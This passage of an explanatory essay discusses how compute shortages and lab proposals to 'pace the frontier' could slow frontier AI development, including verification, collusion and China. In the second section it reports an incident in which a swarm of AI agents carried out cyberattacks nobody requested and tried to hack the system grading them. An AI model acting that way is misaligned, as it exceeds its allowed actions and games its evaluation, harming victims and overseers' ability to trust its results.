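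OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives some support to the second view. In an essay that Parekh discusses, he argues that growing computational power drives progress in machine intelligence, and that better algorithms are discoveries along the way. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. But METR made its observations while Anthropic was adding compute very quickly. The company spent almost as much on compute in the second quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025, so its experience is weak evidence of what happens to a lab that runs short.

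### Slowing down on purpose

Some of the people running AI labs now want to slow the race. In September 2026 Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", in which labs would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. His reasons were the acceleration in AI research since the summer and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

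Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has already committed to doing. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, the United States and its allies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for a law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

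OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal on 30 November. They want labs to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

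A shortage of data centers slows the labs with the weakest credit or the least reliable suppliers, whether or not they are the most careless. A lab that is short of compute may well cut its safety experiments along with the others. Since no rival has promised to hold back, each lab still has a strong incentive to use its compute to get ahead. Rajan welcomes any development that provides more time, but that time is much less useful to governments if the labs spend it racing instead of working on safety.

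An agreement could also be better for ordinary companies. Suppose the lab in the table promised to keep research and training at this year's 60 units, and its rivals did the same. Even during the shortage, it would have 90 units for customers, more than the 80 it had planned for them without a shortage. Banks would get more compute while the models changed more slowly, which is close to what Rajan wants. But it would be difficult to make sure that every lab kept the promise. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as saying that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, so it could be "a critical lever". Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are used for.

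### Who would gain from an agreement?

A coordinated slowdown would ease the labs' finances, but Hsiao found no public evidence that this is their motive, and it fits Anthropic poorly. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year. OpenAI is still losing a lot of money, so it has more to gain from cheaper research. Its leaders still want to pass each limit once they have shown that doing so is safe, so their proposal would postpone some of the spending rather than end it.

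Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning it and doubts that the industry should police itself. A limit on progress could preserve the leader's advantage, but it could also help the labs that are behind. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favorably to Amodei's essay. The labs' interests are too mixed to fully explain the proposals.

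Customers still have reason to be wary of an agreement to slow down. Rajan wrote in May that the labs might earn the profits they need if they merged or colluded. An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like collusion, and it would let them spend less without losing customers to one another. That is a good argument for having a government set the limits and outsiders check them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will not adopt most of its pacing plan unless the whole industry does, so some kind of agreement is probably necessary.

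### Building elsewhere

Schrager's objection that other states will build the data centers one state refuses applies especially to AI labs, which can move their computing more easily than most customers. Training runs and experiments don't require instant replies, so a lab can run them thousands of miles from its researchers, wherever electricity is available. Even chatbot users would hardly notice the fraction of a second that a longer distance adds.

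Labs' ability to relocate is a strong reason to doubt that local moratoriums will slow the race for long, since moving a project delays it by perhaps a year. Relocating helps much less when the problem is money or equipment. A lender who doubts that OpenAI can pay its rent in Virginia will have the same doubt about a data center in France, and a shortage of memory chips affects both sites. Because much of the slowdown so far comes from lenders' doubts and shortages, moving abroad would recover only part of the lost capacity.

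China is the harder case, because if American labs slow down and Chinese labs don't, the Americans lose some of their lead. Amodei rejects a halt in AI development partly for this reason, and wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it seeks an agreement. American labs still have a large lead in compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI adds that labs with little compute can partly make up for it by using it more efficiently. The Chinese lab DeepSeek once came close to OpenAI this way, with a fraction of the training compute.

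An American slowdown might help Chinese labs less than people fear, because they save money by learning from the leaders' results. If the leaders publish and release less, their followers must pay for more experiments themselves. The Chinese labs would probably still catch up somewhat, especially if they kept adding compute while the Americans could not. A shortage that affects only American data centers therefore gives American labs another reason to protect their research, but doing so would hurt the customers who were supposed to gain time from the slowdown.
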